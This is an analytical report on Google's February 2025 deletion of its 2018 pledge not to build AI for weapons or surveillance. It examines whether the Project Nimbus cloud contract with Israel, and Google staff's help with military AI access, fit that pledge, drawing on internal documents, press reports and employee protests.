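# Google's February 2025 AI principles revision and its links to Israeli military contracts

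## The 2018 pledge and the Israeli cloud contract signed while it stood

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. The first version, from June 2018, had a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google promised not to design or deploy four kinds of technology, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped that section.

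In 2021, while the 2018 pledge stood, Google signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Employees and reporters argued for years over whether the contract was compatible with the pledge, and when Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, some of them believed Israel was part of the reason. Judging that claim requires the exact wording of the pledge, which was narrower than most summaries of it, and the terms of the Nimbus contract.

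### Project Maven and the principles of 7 June 2018

The 2018 pledge grew out of a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI to analyse drone footage. Google took a contract under the programme in September 2017. Its June 2018 post *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* called the contract limited, described the work as low-resolution object identification and gave "saving lives" as its overarching intent. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter protesting the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, dates the petition to April and adds that dozens of workers resigned the following month. Google refused to cancel the contract and completed it, but sought no follow-on work.

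On 7 June 2018 Google published its principles in a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Seven of them were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Then came the pledge. Google would "not design or deploy AI" in these areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where there was "a material risk of harm", Google would go ahead only if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would build in "appropriate safety constraints".
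2. Weapons, along with any other technology that had a "principal purpose or implementation" which was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. AI that would "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Press summaries of the 2018 pledge tend to drop its qualifiers. For example, the New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (December 2024) describes Google as ruling out its technology "for weapons, surveillance or human rights violations". The pledge ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and it did not name those norms. The weapons item covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to cause injury, so on a plain reading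 it did not cover a product with many uses, only one of them lethal. The first item left Google to weigh the benefits against the risks.

Some readers saw this at once. Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called the weapons promise "really strong" but thought the surveillance wording left too much room. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked in remarks to Business Insider that appear in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. Kelleher also had doubts about the weapons item, because it did not make clear which weapons Google meant.

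Pichai also said Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's cloud division added productivity tools and "other forms of cloud initiatives", which could cover most of what it sells. BloombergQuint's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* noted that week that the division wanted defence money. The same article reported Google's statement that it would not have bid for Project Maven if the principles had existed earlier. Maven's software identified objects in video but did not fire weapons, so in 2018 Google itself read its principles as ruling out at least one contract for image analysis.

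The seventh principle listed four factors that Google would consider for technology with both harmless and harmful uses. The first was the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily somebody could adapt it to do harm. The second was whether it was unique or generally available, and the third was how large an effect its use would have. The fourth was whether Google was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". Google sells a general-purpose service in the same form to any customer, while it builds or adapts a custom one for a particular customer. Much of the later argument about Israel concerns this difference.

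Google, however, left itself room to depart from the pledge in two ways. Its cloud division wrote on the day of the announcement that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". Google's *AI Principles*, the version issued as a separate document, also adds after the four items that "this list may evolve" as the company's experience deepens.

### What Israel bought

Cloud computing customers rent storage, processing power and software in a supplier's data centres and use them over a network, instead of buying and housing their own machines. Anything a customer runs or keeps there, such as a payroll system or a video archive, is called a workload. The supplier sells a catalogue of services, including AI tools, and often knows little about how any one customer uses them.

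Israel's finance ministry runs Nimbus. The Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* page dates the project to the start of 2019 and lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the ministry's partners. In April 2021 the government chose Amazon and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM for what Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, described as a $1.2 billion project for the public sector and the military. The government signed the contract on 24 May and announced that day that the military would use the services. Scheer (2021), in *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, reported for Reuters that they would go to the government, "the defence system and other groups in the economy", and that the two companies had committed to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract.

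Documents that The New York Times reviewed show that Google estimated it would receive $525 million from Israel's Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of the central government. With local authorities and some healthcare providers, the total came to $1.26 billion over seven years, about two fifths of it from the Defense Ministry. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (May 2025) cites a much larger Google estimate of $3.3 billion for 2023 to 2027. That figure covers the whole Israeli market that a local data centre would open up, including the financial sector and companies such as the drug maker Teva as well as the state, so it does not show what the military would pay.

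This money paid for Google's processing power, data storage and analysis, videoconferencing, and AI tools, including software that detects objects in images and video. The IDF later obtained AI services from Google, some with direct help from Google staff.

### The risks Google saw before it signed

In January 2021, about four months before the signing, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants gave executives a written assessment of the deal. They warned that Google's cloud could play a part in "the facilitation of human rights violations", including Israeli activity in the West Bank. The New York Times first reported this. The Intercept, which obtained the report and a second one from after the award, found passages on Google's limited control. Google would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software. It was "not permitted to restrict the types of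 services and information" that the government moved to the cloud, and this explicitly included the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service also known as Shin Bet. The second report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with little chance for Google to leave. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, with full knowledge of the risks.

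Google had also hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, which advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. According to The New York Times, Google had withheld such tools in other countries but did not do so in Israel. BSR also recommended regular checks on how customers used the services, and proposed writing the AI Principles into the contract so that Israel would agree not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance, or to hurt people. Israel did not add them. This matters for the later dispute because Google signed the contract in 2021 without such a limit on its customer's conduct, even though BSR had proposed one based on Google's promise about its own.

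The two risk assessments show that Google foresaw misuse and knew it would struggle to detect any. They are not evidence that misuse took place, since risk assessments are forecasts whose writers have every reason to list what might go wrong. They also describe an unusually close relationship for a seller of standard software. Google was to form a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and would join drills with the security agencies. Google Cloud offered no other country such an arrangement at the time.

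### Whose rules apply

Google's standing defence is that Nimbus is not directed at "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to ...", and that the ministries using it have agreed to Google's terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy.

The carefully worded "not directed at" sentence describes what the contract is for but doesn't limit what the customer may do. The contract papers in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (December 2024) are much more explicit: the government "may make any use of any service included in the supplier's catalog". A companion document, on third-party software within Nimbus, allows clients to bring in even "vital systems of high sensitivity level". Google has a better case on classified work. According to the internal reports, Nimbus would carry unclassified workloads from the Defense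 Ministry and Shin Bet, while a separate contract code-named "Natrolite" would take the classified ones. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite. But plenty of military work is unclassified, and Google expected the Defense Ministry to be its largest customer under the deal, so it cannot have thought the military was incidental to it.

The Acceptable Use Policy is Google Cloud's set of rules for customers and is separate from the AI Principles. The February 2023 version (Google, 2023) forbade customers to violate other people's legal rights, spread viruses or engage in "illegal activity", under which it listed terrorism and "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". It did not mention weapons or armed forces. The current version has a weapons clause only for Google Maps Platform, and that clause bans only uses that would, or probably would,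 break the law. The Intercept paraphrased the policy as forbidding anything that can cause death or injury, which changes its meaning by leaving out the word "illegal". An army that considers its strikes lawful can sign the policy without giving anything up. Google's staff seem to have understood this, because the second internal report saw a "relatively low risk" of Israel breaching the policy, reasoning that a government was unlikely to post harmful content.

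In October 2024 an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company kept Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles. Walker replied that everything on Google's public cloud came under the Acceptable Use Policy and the terms of service. This did not answer the question, because the policy contains none of the pledge's four exclusions. Even strict enforcement of the policy would not have enforced the pledge.

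Google's ordinary terms probably do not apply anyway. According to an overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement site, only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" governs the cloud services. Israel's finance ministry confirmed to The Intercept that these terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how they differ from the public ones. In December 2020, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay had told executives to expect a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which Israel could change unilaterally.

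Reports conflict on whether Google could cut Israel off for a breach. The New York Times found in Google's files that the Israeli government had acknowledged the company's right to suspend customers who broke its terms or its policy. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported the opposite in the Guardian that October, in *Revealed: Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders*, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry papers. According to these papers, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of service, and would face financial penalties and legal action if they did. The "wink" is a system of coded payments to alert Israel when a foreign court has secretly obtained its data.

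Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. But the leak included a finalised version of the contract, according to Abraham's parallel article for +972 Magazine, which The Wire republished. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The finance ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law baseless, but confirmed that both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations". The Guardian's version looks likelier, though its reporters wrote only that the companies "appear to have accepted" the controls. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Google's second internal report warned that Israel's requirements would prevail in any conflict with Google's terms, so Google could have a right to suspend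 on paper and still be overruled whenever it tried to use it.

According to the Guardian, the contract also bars the companies from restricting Israel's access because of changes in their own policies. If that is right, Google could not have used its AI Principles to withdraw a Nimbus service from the IDF, and deleting the pledge in 2025 gave it no new freedom to provide those services. The pledge could still govern anything Google chose to build for Israel beyond the catalogue.

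### The four exclusions applied to a cloud sale

A defence ministry might buy storage, processing power and a ready-made image-recognition service that any retailer can also buy. The pledge covered only AI, so it would not apply to the storage or processing power, even if the ministry used them for target files. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in the four areas, but it can argue that it designed the image service for no particular customer and that the ministry is the one deploying it. A critic can answer that Google deploys the service in the ordinary sense of the word, because the software runs on Google's machines every time the ministry submits a picture.

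Of the four exclusions, the one on overall harm gives critics their strongest case. Google can weigh the benefits of a modern cloud for a whole government against a risk it regards as small, and the test is only what Google believes. But where the risk is material, Google also undertook to add safety constraints. Its own staff had described the risk, and its consultants had proposed constraints. A supplier with "very limited visibility" and no right to restrict services can add few of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued along these lines in 2026 when it urged Google to act on credible risk without waiting for proof. It conceded that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies concerned.

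Whether the weapons item covers the sale depends on the words "or implementation". The principal purpose of an image-recognition service is to label images, so the sale would easily pass a test based on purpose alone. It would also pass if "implementation" means how customers in general use the service. But if the word means how this customer uses it, and the ministry's analysts mostly run drone footage through it to find people to strike, the item applies. Google would have no way of knowing whether they do. The critics' best precedent is Maven, which also involved finding objects in drone video and which Google said it would not have bid for under the principles. Google's best answer is that it did the Maven work for the Pentagon under a dedicated contract, whereas the ministry chooses services from a catalogue.

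The surveillance exclusion was hard to apply because it set no clear standard. If the ministry used the service to sort pictures from checkpoints in occupied territory, critics would call that a plain breach of international norms. Google could reply that states everywhere watch borders and suspects, and that the pledge named no norm to judge this by. The text did not answer Asaro's 2018 question, so each side could supply its own answer. The exclusion on international law was harder for critics to use because it covered a technology's purpose but not its implementation, and a customer's unlawful use does not give a general-purpose tool an unlawful purpose.

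The four dual-use factors do not settle the matter either. The technology was hardly unique, since three losing bidders had also offered to sell Israel a cloud. The scale was large. Du Boulay told executives that Google's business side believed Nimbus was the world's biggest government purchase of public cloud. The image tool was easy to adapt to harmful uses, as Google's own staff feared. On Google's involvement, the catalogue was general-purpose, but the data centre and the procedures for guarding the government's data were bespoke, and the Classified Team existed for this one customer. None of that amounts to bespoke AI, and whether Google provided any depends on what its engineers did when the IDF asked them for help.

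## Google's AI services for the Israeli military and the staff protests, 2021 to January 2025

Google staff helped the Israeli military obtain or use the company's AI several times in 2023 and 2024. The evidence comes from internal documents that The Washington Post obtained and from a support request that a former employee sent to an American regulator. Most of the other public evidence shows only which tools Israel could buy, or that Israeli officials found commercial clouds useful during the war in Gaza.

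### The tools Israel could buy

*Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (The Intercept, 2022) gave the first detailed account of the AI in Nimbus. It drew on slides and videos from a training portal for Nimbus users. These presented Google Cloud's full range of machine-learning tools, including software for detecting faces, sorting images, tracking objects and guessing emotions from pictures, speech and writing. The materials mentioned courses for particular agencies, with the Ministry of Defense as an example, but did not specify how any agency would use the tools. Most were standard lessons that Google also gave to other customers.

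The difference between two of the products, Cloud Vision and AutoML, matters for the 2018 pledge. Google had already trained Cloud Vision, an image-analysis service, and had limited it so that it could detect a face in a picture but not identify the person. AutoML was a general-purpose tool that let customers train a model on their own data for almost any purpose, then download it and run it outside Google's machines. The IDF could in principle have used it to build a model for finding people in drone video without anyone at Google designing the model or knowing that it existed.

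Two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, must buy any cloud services they need from the Nimbus suppliers unless they get an exemption, according to an Israeli procurement document described in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). The document does not specify the services or which of the two suppliers would provide them. Rafael had said in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon. The Intercept later named Israel Aerospace Industries as a Google customer under Nimbus, but did not report that the firm used Google's AI for weapons.

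Some military use may not have involved a contract. According to The Intercept, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine found in April 2024 that the military was using face recognition in Google Photos, a consumer photo service, to identify Palestinians in Gaza and compile a "hit list". Google would not say whether it allowed this. If the report is right, this was a grave use of Google's AI, but it is not evidence that Google's staff took part.

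### What Israeli officials said about the cloud

On 10 July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky spoke at the IT for IDF conference near Tel Aviv. She commanded Mamram, the military's central computing unit. Urgent Communications' *IDF has rebuffed 3 billion cyberattacks since Oct. 7, colonel claims* describes the unit as essentially the military's IT organisation. +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call obtained a recording of the speech and reported on it that August. Responsible Statecraft reposted their article as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

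Dembinsky said that the ground invasion in late October 2023 had overloaded the army's own systems with new users. Mamram switched on its spare servers and set up another data centre, then turned to commercial suppliers when that was not enough. The logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure appeared twice in her slides. She said that the suppliers' most important advantage was their AI, and that working with them had given the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

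She also used the phrase "weapons platform" to describe the army's internal cloud, not Google's services. The internal cloud runs on military servers and holds applications for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. She did not say which services the army had bought from Google or what those services did. The army told the reporters that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from the internal cloud to the public ones.

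404 Media's *Google Cloud Listed, Then Removed as Sponsor of Israeli Military Tech Conference* (2024) quotes a second account of the talk, the conference organiser's own report, in which Dembinsky also named Google Cloud among the public clouds her unit had used since the war began. Google's logo had disappeared from the conference's list of sponsors the day before the event. The organiser said its inclusion might have been a mistake, but The Intercept (2024) later found internal Google documents that named the company as a co-sponsor. The sponsorship is little evidence of what the military did with Google's AI, though it fits badly with Google's efforts to play down the military as a customer.

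The most serious findings in +972's report concern Amazon. Intelligence sources said the army kept data from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers and had sometimes used it to gather extra information before airstrikes. The reporters could not confirm that this system belonged to Nimbus. The report contains less about Google. Security sources said military purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose sharply after October 2023, and most of the Google and Amazon purchases went through Nimbus. They also said large cloud companies were serving units that handle classified information. Anatoly Kushnir, whose firm helped military units move to the cloud, said the operational side was "definitely not there" but some intelligence material was.

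At another 2024 conference, Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that thanks to the Nimbus public cloud, "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", and that they played a significant part in the victory. He added, "I will not elaborate." The Jerusalem Post, which traces the quotation to the Israeli outlet People and Computers, took it to mean that Nimbus was directly involved in combat. That is a natural reading, and it appears to conflict with Google's statement that the contract is "not directed at" sensitive military work. But Portnoy mentioned neither Google nor AI, and Amazon also supplies the Nimbus cloud.

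### The Washington Post documents

On 21 January 2025, two weeks before the revision, The Washington Post reported on internal Google documents, the clearest evidence that the company's own staff were involved. The documents show that within weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Google employees began pressing to give the Israeli military more access to AI.

The first requests concerned Vertex, Google Cloud's platform for training machine-learning models and running them on a customer's data. The Defense Ministry urgently wanted to use Vertex more, and an employee in the cloud division escalated its requests. According to Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*, a document from November 2023 shows the employee thanking a colleague for handling the matter. Other documents show that employees made further requests for AI access on the military's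 behalf in the spring and summer of 2024.

News outlets disagree about who warned that Israel might go to Amazon. Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* attributes the warning to the Defense Ministry. Middle East Eye attributes it to a Google employee, as does JNS's *Google reportedly ‘rushed’ artificial intelligence to Israel after Hamas attack*, which quotes the Post as saying the ministry would "turn instead to Google's cloud rival Amazon" if Google "didn't quickly provide more access". The attribution to the employee is better supported. The ministry may well have made the threat first, but the documents establish that someone inside Google used the fear of losing a customer as a reason to hurry.

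In November 2024 an employee requested access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for the IDF, which wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio. Ynetnews presumed that this was for "operational purposes". Such an assistant could transcribe intercepted phone calls, but it could also do administrative work such as summarising supply contracts.

None of the documents shows how the military used any of these tools, as the Post acknowledged, and it noted that the same AI can automate office work far from the front. Some of what Google offered during the war was routine, such as the backup, disaster recovery and security monitoring that Google Cloud (2023) was offering Israeli ministries under Nimbus in October 2023. Several retellings discuss the documents alongside Habsora, the system that has given Israeli commanders thousands of targets to strike, and Ynetnews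 presents Habsora as something the documents revealed. The Post had reported on Habsora separately a month earlier. Middle East Eye calls it an internal military tool, and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) likewise describes Israel's AI targeting systems as in-house. Neither connects Habsora to Vertex or Gemini.

The documents therefore cannot show a breach of the weapons exclusion. They are more relevant to the overall-harm exclusion, which required Google to weigh the benefits against any material risk. Google's consultants had already advised against giving the Israeli military machine learning, and by late 2023 that military was fighting a war. The employee gave a commercial reason for moving quickly. Google may have weighed the harm elsewhere, but it declined to comment to the Post, as did Amazon and the military.

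If Israel could already use any service in Google's catalogue, Google employees should not have needed to request access on its behalf. Perhaps the ministry wanted more capacity than its account allowed, or products that Google had not yet opened to it. In either case, Google's staff would have had some discretion, at least over timing, but the AI would not have been custom-built.

### The CloudEx support request

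In July 2024, a customer with an IDF email address asked Google Cloud's support staff for help with a bug. The customer was using Gemini to analyse aerial footage, and the bug sometimes made the software miss drones, soldiers and other objects. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company.

In August 2025, a former Google employee described the exchange in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. The Washington Post reported the complaint in February 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the problem resolved itself after several messages. IBTimes UK writes that Google ran trials "to refine the technology", which sounds more like development than The Jerusalem Post's account does.

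The whistleblower is the only source for the claims that CloudEx was an IDF contractor and that a second Google employee, copied into the exchange, worked on the IDF's account. The whistleblower also links the footage to operations in Gaza, but the complaint contains no specific evidence for the link. The complaint's legal argument is that Google misled investors and regulators by breaking policies it had stated in public and in federal filings. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the SEC does not have to investigate it.

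The whistleblower told the Post that many of their projects had gone through Google's internal AI ethics review, which they called "robust", but that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true". Google denied any double standard. It said its staff had answered "a general use question" with ordinary help-desk information, as they would for any customer, and had given no further technical assistance. The account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which Google said "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

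That last claim is too strong. The Post found that Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 a month would buy about 1,330 more minutes, for a total of nearly 39 hours of footage. The price is for a different product from Gemini, and a low bill suggests a trial rather than daily use. But 39 hours of drone video is enough to be useful to somebody looking for soldiers.

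Google's defence is stronger when judged against the pledge's wording. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and answering a question about a bug is quite different from designing a military application. For the weapons exclusion to apply, a critic would have to show that this use counted as the technology's "implementation" and that it directly facilitated injury. The footage might have been used to choose targets, track the army's own troops or test the software. To show that the surveillance exclusion applied, a critic would need to know who was being watched and where, and those facts are also missing.

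The spending figure matters less than Google suggested, because none of the four exclusions had a minimum size, although scale was one of the dual-use factors. The task closely resembles Google's work on Project Maven, but a support reply is much smaller than a Pentagon contract, so the case is not a proven breach. Still, Google's staff helped a user with a military address to find soldiers in aerial video while the company was assuring the public that its Israeli contract was not directed at such work.

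### The staff protests

Employees had argued that Nimbus was incompatible with the AI Principles long before any of these documents became public. In an open letter published in the Guardian within months of the contract's signing in 2021, hundreds of Google and Amazon workers called on the companies to cut ties with the Israeli military. The campaign continued as No Tech for Apartheid, a group of technology workers and activists opposed to both companies' contracts with Israel.

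Ariel Koren, a Google employee, told The Intercept in July 2022 that Google had given staff no details of the Nimbus contract's scope and had not explained how it could supply Israel's government and military "while upholding the ethical commitments the company has made". She said the company had retaliated against her for raising concerns about Nimbus, and she resigned later that year. Another employee told The Intercept that Google interpreted its principles so narrowly that they did not apply to companies or governments buying its cloud services.

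If that was Google's reading, a spokesperson contradicted it in 2024 by telling TIME that Google complied with the AI Principles both when developing AI technologies and when "making them available to customers". But when Kent Walker answered an employee that October, he cited only Google's rules for customers. Staff had reason to be confused about whether the pledge limited what cloud customers could do with Google's AI.

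The war made the protests larger. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024) describes how Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, interrupted a speech by the company's managing director for Israel in New York on 4 March 2024. Hatfield shouted that he refused to build technology "that powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance". In April, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people at first and about 50 in all. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, the company gave "disruptive behavior" as its reason. That summer more than 100 employees wrote to management and the company's human rights team, asking them to review the work for Israel's Defense Ministry. An anonymous employee told the Post that Google had not granted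 the request.

Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts. The letter linked to TIME's reporting on Google's contract with the Israeli Defense Ministry, though it named no army and the signatories wrote that it was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google Cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent military users from regaining access.

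The letter claimed that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the AI Principles. That overstates what Google had promised, since Pichai had said in 2018 that work with armed forces would continue. The letter's stronger point was that Google's standard statement about Nimbus did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or "mass surveillance", and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms. Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the things it asked for, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

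When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a commitment that nobody would use the company's technology for military or surveillance purposes, which gave staff a much broader promise to look back to than the 2018 pledge. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other AI research team. An independent ethics board meant to oversee Google's use of DeepMind's technology met only once before the AI Principles replaced it. Google Cloud then sold DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries, including Israel's Defense Ministry. The 2014 commitment would have required Google to refuse the IDF's November 2024 request for Gemini whatever the assistant was for, but the 2018 pledge allowed Google to agree without asking about its purpose, unless the company saw a material risk of harm.

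## The February 2025 revision and Google's reasons for it

On Tuesday 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of its AI Principles without the 2018 pledge. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported the deletion that day in The Washington Post, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. They found the pledge still in place in an Internet Archive copy from the previous Thursday, 30 January.

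Google did not announce that it had removed anything. It added the note "We've made updates to our AI Principles" above Pichai's 2018 post, with directions to the new version. The old text remains below, including all four exclusions and Pichai's assurance that the company is "not developing AI for use in weapons", and the note does not identify which parts Google has withdrawn.

Google explained the revision in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They began with the company's annual report on responsible AI and an update to its safety framework for advanced models, then introduced three new "core tenets" for the AI Principles. They did not mention the list of exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its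 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google gave The Post the same response and declined to answer its specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

### The old text and the new

The new AI Principles have three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". The table compares Google's 2018 promises relevant to military work and surveillance with what replaced them.

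| Subject | 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Where the risk is material, proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and add safety constraints | Develop AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks"; use safeguards "to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Weapons | No weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Nothing |
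| Surveillance | No surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with user goals, social responsibility", and those same principles |
| Technology with harmless and harmful uses | Consider its purpose, uniqueness and scale, and how far Google is involved | Nothing in the AI Principles; the blog post keeps the question of bespoke or general-purpose work |
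| Privacy | Opportunity for notice and consent, and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data" | "Promoting privacy and security" |

The weapons exclusion had limits, but if a technology fell under it, Google would not build it, however useful it might be. Under the new text, Google can build a weapon if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

That test is the main commitment Google kept from 2018, but it kept the weaker of two versions. In 2018 Google promised to weigh benefits against risks both in its first principle, on being socially beneficial, and in the pledge's item on overall harm. The new sentence closely follows the first principle. It omits the word "only" and the specific duty to add safety constraints wherever there is a material risk of harm, and it appears under "Bold innovation". Google's leaders still describe the test as a condition.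 Hassabis said that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm" when he discussed military work in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

The old principles excluded technologies whose purpose violated international law. Under the new ones, Google's oversight is meant to "align with" international law, and Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* objects that Google does not explain how. The new clause also lists the law alongside "user goals" without ranking them, which leaves unclear which takes priority if the user is an army whose goals conflict with the law. The new clause is wider in one respect, because oversight and due diligence could in principle cover what customers do with a technology, while the old exclusion covered only its purpose. But Google has promised only to have these procedures,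 and having them would not prevent it from making a sale.

In their blog post, Manyika and Hassabis went a little further than the AI Principles. They wrote that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, and that the company would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. They did not explain how the answer would affect a decision. Presumably bespoke work for an army would get closer scrutiny than a standard cloud service. They left out two of the 2018 factors, the scale of a technology's effects and how easily someone could adapt it for harm.

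The safety framework that Google updated the same day deals with dangerous abilities in advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or a system's capacity to undermine human control. It does not set a policy on whether Google should build weapons or surveillance tools for governments.

The version of Google's *Our AI Principles* online in August 2026 has the same clauses as the 2025 document. In the preamble, Google now hopes that others will build "bold and responsible solutions", where it previously wrote only "solutions". The document still has no list of excluded applications.

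In the foreword to its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February 2026, Google wrote that it had updated the AI Principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI. The foreword does not mention that the update removed any commitments. The accompanying post, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), calls the AI Principles "north star standards" that guide research, products and business decisions, whereas Pichai called them "concrete standards" in 2018. The newer phrase suits the revised principles, which set a general direction but contain few commitments specific enough for anyone to show that Google had broken them. The *Progress Report* also describes how Google looks for signs of misuse after a launch, but only in its "consumer products", which would not normally include a defence ministry's cloud account.

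### Google's stated reasons and the objections to them

Manyika and Hassabis gave four reasons for the revision as general background to the new principles. They did not connect any of these reasons to a particular deletion.

Google's first reason was that AI had grown from "a niche research topic in the lab" into a general-purpose technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. Hassabis made the argument more sharply to Axios the following week, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said large language models were no longer confined to a few companies and there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, many of them open source.

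This argument has some merit. If an army can download a capable model from somebody else, Google's refusal to supply one prevents less harm than it might have in 2018. Google also cannot know what billions of users do with its products. But the 2018 principles already allowed for technology with many uses. If the words "or implementation" in the weapons exclusion had become unworkable, Google could have deleted them and kept the rest.

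Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought the deletion meant the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Bloomberg). This was a prediction, and Mitchell did not point to a weapons project under way. It does highlight a gap in the general-purpose argument, which does not explain why Google should stop promising not to build things designed to injure people.

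The post's next reason was that common standards now exist. Manyika and Hassabis mentioned frameworks from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, and noted that Google now organised its annual report around a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. In the foreword to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, also attributed the update to the spread of AI and these new frameworks, but did not mention geopolitics or national security.

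This is the weakest of the four reasons. To Human Rights Watch, how easily Google dropped its own red lines showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, and the same objection applies to standards that companies are free to ignore. Even *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch that is friendly to the revision, concedes that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat. The new standards were therefore missing in the area the weapons exclusion had covered. Hassabis himself told Axios (2025) that month that international rules work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder.

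Manyika and Hassabis also cited a global competition for leadership, writing, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis added in Paris that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited and capable". This is hard to reconcile with his other argument, that AI models are now a commodity. If they are, governments have less need of Google in particular, and if Google can offer something unique, its refusal would still make a difference.

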